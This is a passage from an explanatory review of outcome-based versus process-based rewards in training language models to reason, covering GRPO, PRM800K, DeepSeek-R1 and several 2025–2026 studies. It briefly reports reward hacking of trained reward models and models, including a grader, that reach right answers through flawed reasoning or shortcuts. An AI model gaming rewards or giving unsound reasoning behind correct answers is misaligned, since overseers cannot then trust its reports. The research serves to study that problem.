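To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning, and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. One of the four benchmarks was AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The results show that the model often has partial access to the answer before it reasons, though the percentages are not values of *q*, since a solution has to settle on one answer.

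Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some answers during its earlier training. As evidence, the list contained the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. But memory may not be the whole explanation. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a close estimate than a recollection. The distinction doesn't matter for the Bayes calculation, because memory and estimation each raise *q* far above the rate for random guessing.

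Writing new problems removes the benefit of memorized answers but leaves other shortcuts in place. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, had medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad write 200 new test problems about inequalities. In one type of problem, the model has to find the best constant in an inequality. A simple case is the largest *C* for which

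$$a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$$

holds for all positive *a* and *b*. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives 2 ≥ *C*, and 2 is indeed the answer. But this shows only that *C* can't be larger than 2. A proof also has to show that 2 works for every *a* and *b*, which follows because *a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) equals (√*a* − √*b*)² and a square is never negative. The other type of problem asks which relation holds between two expressions and offers six options, so even a random guess is right about 17% of the time.

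Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models on problems with definite answers that no model could have memorized, and used other models to judge the steps. Accuracy fell by up to 65.5% when solutions had to pass these judges as well as reach the correct answer, and OpenAI's o1 scored only 8.0%. The judges agreed well with human labels on average, but the one that looked for calculation errors was right in only 68% of the cases it flagged. Because a solution had to pass every judge, the scores probably understate how many solutions were sound. Still, the drop is too large for that one judge's errors to explain.

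More capable models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning less often, but they still do it. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 rested on flawed reasoning. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary questions.

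### Does an outcome reward favor sound reasoning?

In training, an outcome reward can be useful even if many correct solutions are unsound, as long as sound reasoning earns more on average. Wen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for GRPO. They drop the assumption that sound reasoning is always right and write α for its rate of success. The probability that a correct solution is sound becomes *s*α / (*s*α + (1 − *s*)*q*). In a large group of answers, the average amounts by which GRPO encourages or discourages a solution are

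$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha - q)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(\alpha - q)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore encourages sound reasoning on average whenever α is greater than *q*. With *s* = 0.1, α = 1 and *q* = 0.3, sound solutions get about +1.30 and unsound ones about −0.15.

This condition is much weaker than a low *q*, and its consequence is weaker too. The −0.15 is an average over all unsound solutions, and an unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets the same +1.30 as a sound one. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are sound, 20% recall a memorized answer that is always right, and 70% are blunders that are always wrong. The condition holds, since *q* is 20/90, or about 0.22, and training discourages the blunders. If the sound and memorized solutions grow in proportion, the model ends up with every answer right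 but only a third of its solutions sound. All answers then get the same reward, so training no longer favors the sound solutions.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that sound reasoning may not always produce correct answers more often than unsound reasoning, because a model can have biases from earlier training that happen to lead to right answers. In that case, rewarding correct answers can reinforce incorrect reasoning. When they trained a model, a substantial fraction of its solutions to easier problems remained flawed even after nearly all the answers were correct.

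### How much information do outcomes contain about steps?

A developer could try to work out which steps were good from thousands of outcomes taken together. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, this doesn't require far more data than learning from step labels, contrary to what many researchers believed.

They treat a solution as a sequence of *H* steps. At each step the model is in some state, takes an action and earns a step reward. The developer sees every step reward under process supervision, but only their sum under outcome supervision. The sums can still show how step rewards differ, without anyone grading a step. In an invented example, a model chooses A or B and then C or D, and the totals are 1 for AC, 0.5 for AD, 0.5 for BC and 0 for BD. Comparing AC with BC shows that A is worth 0.5 more than B, and comparing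 AC with AD shows that C is worth 0.5 more than D.

In the general method, the developer looks for the step-reward function whose sums best fit the observed totals. The developer then uses this function to fill in step rewards for a second batch of data, and applies any training algorithm designed for process supervision. For any model, the fitted function predicts an average total reward, and the main theorem limits how far this can be from the truth. With high probability and up to a constant factor,

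$$\text{error} \le H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of solutions in the data, |ℛ| the number of candidate reward functions, δ the permitted probability of failure and *C* a measure of coverage. To keep the error fixed, *n* has to grow with *H*³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by eight. Jia and colleagues count this as no significant statistical disadvantage, since the requirement grows as a power of *H* rather than exponentially.

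Coverage describes how well the data represent the choices that the newly trained model will make. For each state and action, one divides how often the new model reaches that state and takes that action by how often this happened in the data, and *C* is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the data come from a model that chose left or right at random at each of 20 steps, and the new model always chooses left. If a state records only the step number, half the data contain the new model's choice at each step, so *C* is 2. But the whole sequence of 20 left choices has a probability of only about one in a million in the data, so the ratio for whole sequences is about a million. Researchers had thought outcome supervision might need coverage of whole sequences.

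The proof has to account for errors that cancel. If the fitted function rates an early step too high and a later one too low by the same amount, the total is still correct. To do this, Jia and colleagues use the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state depends only on that state, not on how the model reached it. Different beginnings that lead to the same state therefore share the same continuations. Errors that vary from one beginning to another can't all cancel against those continuations, so they show up in the totals.

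The theorem depends on the assumption that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. If the step rewards are the annotators' marks, the pens solution with cancelling errors violates this assumption, because its marks add up to 0 but its outcome is 1. A developer can always satisfy the assumption by giving the whole reward to the last step, but then the step rewards no longer measure whether the steps are sound. The theorem would still help the developer find a model that scores well on outcomes, but that model might rely on shortcuts.

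The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data are independent samples from one fixed model. Coverage is a particular difficulty for language models. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, so only one sequence leads to each state. Jia and colleagues note that the two kinds of coverage are then essentially the same. Process supervision needs coverage too, so this doesn't put outcome supervision at a disadvantage, but it weakens the guarantee for both.

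A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies a model that collects new data as it learns. Outcome supervision is again nearly as efficient as process supervision if a single distribution of data could cover everything the candidate models might do. Without this condition, even a very short task can be far harder to learn from outcomes than from step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the reward depends on *d* features. Learning from step rewards takes a number of attempts that grows roughly with *d*², but learning from outcomes alone takes a number that grows at least exponentially in *d*. Doubling *d* roughly quadruples the first number and squares the lower limit on the second.

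Jia and colleagues also examine a popular way to derive step rewards from outcomes. A developer stops a solution after some step, lets a model finish it many times, and counts how often the answer is right. Suppose the success rate was 0.5 before the step and is 0.6 after it. The step's Q-value is 0.6, and its advantage is the increase of 0.1. They prove that using advantages as step rewards doesn't change which model is best, while using Q-values can make a worse model look best. For example, a step that merely repeats the previous one leaves the success rate at 0.6, so its advantage adds nothing to the total reward, but its Q-value adds another 0.6. Neither number measures whether a step is sound, and a false step that makes the right answer more likely has a positive advantage.

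### Training a grader on outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes to train a grader rather than a model that solves problems. The grader receives a problem and a solution it didn't write, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step marks don't affect the reward, but training should make the grader better at checking steps if that is the best way to predict whether the answer is correct.

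Two theorems make this more precise. Let *D* be whether the final answer is correct, *Y* the true labels of the steps, *R* the network's internal representation of the solution before it starts reasoning, and *Z* the reasoning it writes. Entropy, written *H*( ), measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. *I*(*Z*; *D* | *R*) is the information that the written reasoning adds about the outcome. If the grader's prediction is wrong with probability *P*ₑ, and *H*_b(*P*ₑ) is the entropy of a yes/no event with that probability, the first theorem is

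$$I(Z; D \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e).$$

In words, if the outcome was uncertain before the grader reasoned and its predictions are now accurate, the reasoning must have supplied the missing information. The second theorem connects this to the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge I(Z; D \mid R) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if someone knew the correct label of every step. If this term is small, reasoning that contains information about the outcome must also contain information about the steps.

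Suppose the grader starts with no information about the outcome (1 bit of uncertainty) and ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). Its reasoning then contains at least 0.53 bits of information about the outcome. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning also contains at least 0.53 bits about the steps. But if someone who knew all the step labels could still predict the outcome only 80% of the time, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty would remain. Subtracting that from 0.53 gives a lower bound of −0.19, which guarantees nothing. The grader could then reach 90% accuracy even if its reasoning contained very little information about whether the steps were right.

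Even in the favorable case, the theorems guarantee at most 1 bit of information, because the outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. Reasoning that revealed only that there was an error somewhere could satisfy both theorems, so the claim that outcome training teaches a grader to locate errors rests on the experiments.

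Those results are strong in mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, as graders on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome. They tested both on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. One version improved from 63.8 to 77.7, and the other, which writes longer reasoning, improved from 60.3 to 85.2. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on step labels from other models, scored 78.3. The written reasoning was essential, since training improved the first version's score by only 0.7 points when it had to output labels without it.

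Some of Fan and colleagues' other results are less encouraging. Two annotators checked 60 judgments by the 77.7-point grader and found that it had located the error and explained it correctly in 38 of them. When the better grader had to choose among eight solutions to a problem, it picked a correct one 73.3% of the time, up from 72.8% before training. Outcome training improved error-finding when the model was trained to judge solutions, but not when it was trained to produce them. After the first version was trained with outcome rewards to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

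They expect the benefit to shrink under four conditions, three of which correspond to terms in the theorems. If the grader can predict the outcome from the solution's superficial features, its reasoning doesn't need to add much. If training fails to make the grader's predictions accurate, its reasoning may contain little information about the outcome. If the steps and the outcome are only loosely linked, the grader can predict the outcome without learning much about the steps. The fourth condition is a model too weak to check a solution step by step in its reasoning. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, seems to have found a shortcut, since its outcome predictions kept improving while its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined.

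The effect of a loose link between answer and reasoning is visible in Fan and colleagues' tests on tasks where a model searches for information or uses software tools. On average, graders became only 2.5 to 5.4 points better at finding the first error, and one grader became worse on a set of search questions. Fan and colleagues explain that models often fail these tasks because they leave out a useful action or gather too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

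### What a task needs besides a fixed standard

Knowing that a task has a fixed standard answers only the first of the four questions about it. All of the results above depend on further features, which a task can lack even when it has a definite answer.

| Required feature | Where it is needed | Task that lacks it despite a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound reasoning is seldom right | Bayes calculation | Saying whether 1,001 is prime |
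| Sound reasoning is right more often than unsound reasoning | Wen and colleagues | A question whose answer the model memorized but often fails to derive |
| Step rewards add up to the outcome | Jia and colleagues | The pens problem, with annotators' marks as rewards |
| The data cover the choices the trained model will make | Jia and colleagues | Diagnosis of a disease that is missing from the data |
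| Correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome | Fan and colleagues | Finding a fact in unreliable web pages |
| The outcome is hard to predict without checking | Fan and colleagues | Grading solutions when the wrong ones are all unusually short |

Steps and outcome are closely linked only if sound steps lead to a right answer and a wrong step usually leads to a wrong one. In arithmetic, sound steps always lead to a right answer, but errors sometimes cancel and leave the answer right. In diagnosis, even a wrong answer is weak evidence of a mistake in reasoning, because careful doctors sometimes miss rare diseases.

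Correct forecasts can be even weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose someone asks every month whether a government will fall within the next month. Careful analysts are right 95% of the time, and people who always say "no" are right 90% of the time. If 10% of forecasts come from careful analysts and the rest from people who always say "no", a correct forecast raises the probability of careful analysis only from 0.10 to about 0.105, even though the standard is fixed and anyone can check the result.

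Developers can sometimes make a correct answer better evidence of sound reasoning by changing the question. For example, they can ask for the prime factors of 1,001 instead of whether it is prime. The answer, 7 × 11 × 13, is much harder to guess and just as easy to check. They can also require right answers to two versions of a problem with different numbers. If a shortcut works 30% of the time and its successes are independent, it passes both versions only 9% of the time, and with *s* = 0.1 the probability that a correct pair is sound rises from 0.27 to about 0.55. But successes often aren't independent. Assuming that the best rectangle is a square gives the right answer for every perimeter, so adding the wall would expose that shortcut but changing the 40 meters to 60 would not.

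## Which kind of grading has produced better mathematical results?

Researchers have compared the two kinds of grading in mathematics since 2022, with differing results. This seems partly due to differences in how each team used the grades and what it counted as success. Process grading made little difference to accuracy on grade-school problems, but a year later it clearly outperformed outcome grading on competition problems. In 2025, DeepSeek reached far higher scores with a training method that rewarded right answers and ignored the content of the steps.

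### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process grading on a task in ordinary language. The comparison is now dated. Their 70-billion-parameter model, given five worked examples in its prompt, got 41.5% of GSM8K's test problems wrong even with a majority vote over 96 attempts.

The team trained some versions of the model to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, which is a form of process supervision. Other versions started with only the five examples and then learned from their own attempts. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions to every problem and trained on those with the right final answer. The team also tried replacing this answer check with a reward model. The outcome reward model picked the best of 96 complete solutions, whereas the process reward model picked the best of 96 candidates for each step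 before the model wrote the next one.

At test time, every version again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose which one to return. Annotators then checked 200 correctly answered problems per version for wrong steps.

| Training | Choice among test solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
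| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, then right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

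With a majority vote, the model trained on right answers was almost as accurate as the one trained to imitate people (23.5% against 22.3% error), although its training needed only an answer key. But its correct answers contained wrong steps much more often, an estimated 19.8% of the time. The estimates of wrong steps are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it and rises to 31.7% if one annotator is enough, and this range overlaps with the one for imitation (4.8% to 18.0%). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the grading, because one model learned by imitation and the other by trial and error.

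Although the outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, using it to choose solutions cut the imitation version's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, nearly as much as using the process reward model did. When Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with two sets of labels for the same steps, the predictions agreed with the human labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time.

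One possible explanation is that the model judges each step before it has seen the rest of the solution. If a solution begins well and goes wrong later, its early steps are still labeled "incorrect" because of the outcome, which no reader could know at that point. But the result was similar when the team looked only at final steps, where the model has seen the whole solution. The team suspects that the model finds it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer itself. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where unsound steps seldom lead to the right answer.

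This finding may explain why training against the outcome reward model worked better than training on right answers directly. When an outcome reward model chose the test solutions in both cases, the five-example version had a trace error of 12.4% after training on right answers and 5.5% after training against the reward model. Unlike the answer check, the reward model could reject a solution that reached the right answer through bad steps.

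Reward models also helped identify which problems the system should decline. When the imitation version declined the 30% of problems on which the process reward model was least confident, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. For the version trained on right answers, the reduction was only threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence from the steps more reliably when the steps are usually sound.

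### Competition problems in 2023

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the MATH collection of competition problems and built the solver and both reward models from GPT-4. They had step labels for 75,000 solutions, compared with 1,560 in the earlier study, and released them as a dataset called PRM800K.

The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Each of these contained a mistake that the reward model had missed, and a reward model learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes. They then retrained the reward model and repeated the procedure, ten times in all. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as selecting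 them at random.

The team trained the outcome reward model on a separate set of solutions, 100 per problem, labelled by their final answers. This set was about ten times as large as the process reward model's. The team considered each set the best they could make for its kind of supervision, but acknowledged that the difference between the sets prevents a strict comparison.

For the test, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one per problem. The process reward model's pick had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did slightly better than a majority vote, but both were well behind the process reward model. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, as the verifier built by Cobbe and colleagues also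 had.

One of the test problems was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The solver got this right in 0.1% of its attempts, or about two of the 1,860. A majority vote is unlikely to pick an answer that rare, but the process reward model ranked a correct solution first.

Some MATH problems had probably appeared in the models' training data, so the team also used questions from newly released exams. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

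| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process reward model came first on every exam. The outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. Its overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC competitions, where few solutions were right and voting did badly.

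### Two baselines for outcome grading

To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so their large process reward model took the annotators' place. They compared three kinds of label:

- **Final-answer check:** the solution is right if its answer matches the key.
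- **Outcome label from the large model:** the solution is right if the large model accepts every step, but the label doesn't show where a mistake is.
- **Process labels from the large model:** each step has a label, up to the first mistake.

The pens solution with errors that cancel out would pass the final-answer check. The large model's outcome label would mark it wrong without giving a reason, and the process labels would mark "12 × 8 = 98" as the mistake.

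Process labels gave the best results with every amount of data, and the final-answer check gave the worst. Outcome grading did worse partly because it accepted false positives and partly because it didn't show where the mistakes were. Correcting only the false positives improved its results noticeably, but process labels still did better.

Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's outcome labels the more relevant baseline, because false positives are arguably more common in MATH than in many other domains. But they invite readers to decide for themselves, and there is a good reason to prefer the final-answer check as the baseline. Producing the large model's outcome labels required a grader that could judge every step. A developer who has only an answer key has no such grader, so the final-answer check is their realistic alternative to process grading.

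In the same experiment, Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision did better as the amount of data grew. They conclude that Uesato and colleagues saw a tie in 2022 because they had few step labels. This is plausible, but the later study also used a stronger model and harder problems. And because Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels, they started their process reward model from the parameters of their outcome reward model, which may have made the two models behave alike.

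### From step scores to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used reward models to train the solver, not just to select solutions. It introduced an algorithm for this called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has an outcome version and a process version. In the outcome version, every token of a solution gets the same number, as in the pens example. In the process version, a reward model scores each step, and the algorithm adjusts each score by subtracting the average of all the step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's number is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later steps.

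If the reward model gives 1 to each correct step and 0 to each incorrect step in the same four answers to the pens problem, the eight scores average 0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct step about +0.77 and an incorrect one about −1.29.

| Solution | Outcome version, every token | Process version, first step | Process version, second step |
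|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 6 = 90 | +0.58 | −2.58 | −1.29 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 90 (two answers) | +0.58 | +1.55 | +0.77 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 80 | −1.73 | −0.52 | −1.29 |

The process version discourages the false line "12 × 8 = 98", which the outcome version encourages. The process version still slightly discourages the true first line of the last solution, because the later mistake counts against that line.

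In a *DeepSeekMath* experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process grading produced better results than outcome grading on two benchmarks. Both methods used trained reward models rather than checking answers directly. *DeepSeekMath* also cautions that about 20% of the annotations in the PRM800K dataset are wrong, even though trained annotators made them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the turn to outcome rewards

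A year later, the same company took a different approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base without first seeing any worked solutions. One of its two equally weighted rewards was for a right answer or for code that passed its tests. The other was for putting the trace between the required markers, whatever the trace contained.

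GRPO turned this reward into an update. For each question *q*, the model wrote 16 answers *o*₁ to *o*₁₆, and the algorithm adjusted their rewards as in the pens example. The adjusted reward *A*ᵢ is called the answer's advantage. Leaving the format reward aside, if a share *p* of the answers is right, then

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

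If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is about +3.87 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If 15 are right, each of them gets about +0.26 and the wrong one gets about −3.87. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to increase

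$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

Here *G* is the number of answers, and ρᵢ is the probability of an answer after the adjustment divided by its probability before. Making an answer more probable increases the sum if its advantage is positive and decreases it if its advantage is negative. The "clip" limits how much a single batch can change the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, making a good answer more than 20% more probable brings no further gain. The last term penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

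An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward from each point in an answer. That network is usually about as large as the model, and predicting the final result from a partial answer is difficult. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computation.

R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, and nobody had to grade a reasoning step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. It scored 95.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. During training, its reasoning traces grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives, although neither habit was explicitly rewarded.

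These results show that outcome rewards can be enough for very high accuracy, but they don't show that process rewards would have done worse. R1-Zero had a much stronger starting point than the models of 2022. Guo and colleagues note that the base model's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could make the good ones more frequent.

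They decided against process reward models because, in their experience, trained reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the work. Both reasons apply equally to outcome reward models, which they also rejected. They were choosing between a fixed rule and a trained grader. In mathematics, a fixed rule can check an answer but usually not a step, so choosing the fixed rule led to outcome grading.

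They also avoided imitation at the start because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. So for the finished R1, they added example solutions in a conversational style and a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This reward applied to the trace but not to its soundness, and it slightly reduced performance. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a little above R1-Zero, but only 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad benchmark where R1-Zero had scored 88.1%.

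A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls DeepSeek's model "quite influential" among people working on AI.

### Comparisons in small models in 2026

Process rewards have continued to do well in direct comparisons. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K with five mixtures of process and outcome reward. They tested it on 1,319 problems.

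| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Half and half | 57.4% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |

The model scored 33.1% before training, but it had to answer without writing any reasoning, so part of each gain may come simply from writing out steps.

The process reward was the share of steps that matched the calculations in GSM8K's worked solution, with a penalty for very long traces. It needed no reward model, but it could penalize a sound solution that used a different method. For the pens problem, someone could take the 6 pens from one box, leaving 2, and add the 88 pens in the other eleven boxes to get 90. This is correct, but if the worked solution calculates 96 and then 90, at most the last step would match.

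This process reward can distinguish between wrong answers. The model wrote five answers to each question in training. If it has a 5% chance of solving a question, all five attempts fail 77% of the time. An outcome reward then gives them all the same score, which leaves GRPO no differences to train on. A process reward can still give a higher score to the attempt with the most correct steps. This may matter most for weak models, which fail more often.

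Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once and describe the ten-point gap as indicative. The test set is large enough that the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap, but another training run might produce a different gap.

The paper's claim that process rewards also improved the reasoning doesn't fit its own data. According to the abstract, the process-only model's steps were more valid and its traces closer to the right length. But in a closer analysis of 45 questions, GPT-4o judged only 22% of the process-only model's traces valid, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 60% for the mixture with 90% process reward. The process-only traces were furthest from the length of the worked solutions. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few questions.

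*GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports results for somewhat larger models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Its method rewards steps based on changes in the model's beliefs as it writes, so it doesn't need a separate process reward model. The method had higher average accuracy and shorter traces than ordinary GRPO and several recent variants, and it also did better than a version that used a trained process reward model. The result supports rewarding steps, but it doesn't show that the steps became more valid, because a change in the model's beliefs is not a judgment that a step is sound. Even the larger model has about one percent of the parameters of R1-Zero.

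### How reliable are the reported gains?

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many reported gains from RLVR are provisional. They accept that the method works in mathematics and code, but think common ways of measuring its effect exaggerate how much reasoning has improved.

Giving the trained model more attempts than the model it is compared with exaggerates the gain from training. Suppose a base model solves each problem 20% of the time and training raises this to 40%. With one attempt each, the gap is 20 percentage points. With eight independent attempts each, the base model solves 83% of problems at least once and the trained model solves 98%, so the gap is 15 points. But if the trained model gets eight attempts and the base model gets one, the gap is 78 points. When Tu and colleagues reran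 published models under matched conditions, several well-known gains shrank substantially or disappeared. For two models, the reported and reproduced AIME scores differed by about 6 and 8 points.

Another problem is that trained models decline fewer questions. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but only modestly accurate on the additional ones it answered. Between two 14-billion-parameter models, unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 103, while accuracy on the questions both attempted fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. A model trained by imitation showed nearly the same pattern, so outcome rewards are not the only cause.

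The last problem is contamination, meaning that benchmark questions were in the training data. Tu and colleagues test for it by giving a model part of a question, and they treat scores on contaminated benchmarks as evidence of memory rather than reasoning.

These problems contribute to a dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or makes it choose more reliably among solutions it could already write. *DeepSeekMath* supports the second view, because reinforcement learning improved the model's majority-vote accuracy but not the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. Tu and colleagues also cite evidence for the first view. Some longer training runs produced solutions that researchers could not get by sampling the base model, and gains can look larger when an attempt must have valid reasoning as well as a right answer to count as a success.

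Their criticism mostly concerns comparisons between a model before and after training. It applies less to a comparison between two trained models with the same starting point and number of attempts, such as the one by Palandye and colleagues, because contamination would probably affect both models. But Tu and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much results vary between runs, which isn't possible for that comparison.

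### Why there is no single winner

The experiments differ in what the grades were for, where the step grades came from and what counted as success.

| Study | Use of the grades | Source of step grades | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Training and selection | Worked solutions and annotators | Accuracy and soundness |
| Lightman and colleagues | Selection | Annotators, or a model trained on their labels | Accuracy |
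| *DeepSeekMath* | Training | Reward model | Accuracy |
| Guo and colleagues | Training | None for R1-Zero | Accuracy |
| *GRPO-VPS* | Training | The model's own beliefs | Accuracy and length |
| Palandye and colleagues | Training | Worked solutions | Accuracy and validity |

Lightman and colleagues used grades to select solutions, while DeepSeek was choosing grades for training, and this difference can reconcile their results with DeepSeek's decision. In selection, a reward model's mistakes affect only which existing solution is chosen, but over thousands of training updates the solver can learn to write whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly. A process reward model can therefore be better than an outcome reward model at selecting from a fixed pool of solutions and still be a poor source of rewards for a long training run.

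The comparison also depends on cost. Developers can check millions of solutions against an answer key, whereas labeling the steps of 75,000 solutions for PRM800K took a large annotation effort. Even if a model learns more from each solution with process grading, outcome grading may produce better results because it can use far more solutions. Lightman and colleagues compared the methods on equal numbers of solutions, which is informative about the value of a label but not about what a developer can achieve with a fixed budget.

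The choice of measure can reverse the ranking within a single study. Palandye and colleagues trained a process-only model that had the highest accuracy, but the fewest valid traces of the models they examined in detail.

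## What does training on final answers alone do to the reasoning?

An outcome reward affects the trace only through the answer. Training tends to reinforce a step that makes the right answer more likely. If a step doesn't affect the answer, the reward doesn't keep it from becoming false or vague, or from disappearing. Most of the comparisons in mathematics measured accuracy and didn't check whether this happens. Several studies from 2026 examined the traces, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and found that accuracy often improves while the traces get worse.

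### Chess traces that a program can check

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses chess, where a program that analyzes positions (an engine) can supply reference values for many intermediate claims without human graders or reward models. The model has to find the best move in a position with 27 legal moves on average.

The team first trained the models to imitate 10,000 synthetic traces written to a fixed template. Each trace analyzes three candidate moves and then names the best move. The analysis of each candidate covers captures, checks and checkmates, the likely continuation, the size of the advantage and the player's chance of winning. Every claim has a predictable place, so a simple program can extract it and compare it with the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a widely used chess engine.

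Win-rate error is the average gap between the winning chance stated in the trace and the engine's estimate. Consistency is the share of positions in which the trace recommends the candidate with the highest stated winning chance. A trace that gives one move a 60% chance of winning and another 80%, then recommends the first, is inconsistent even if the first move is the best.

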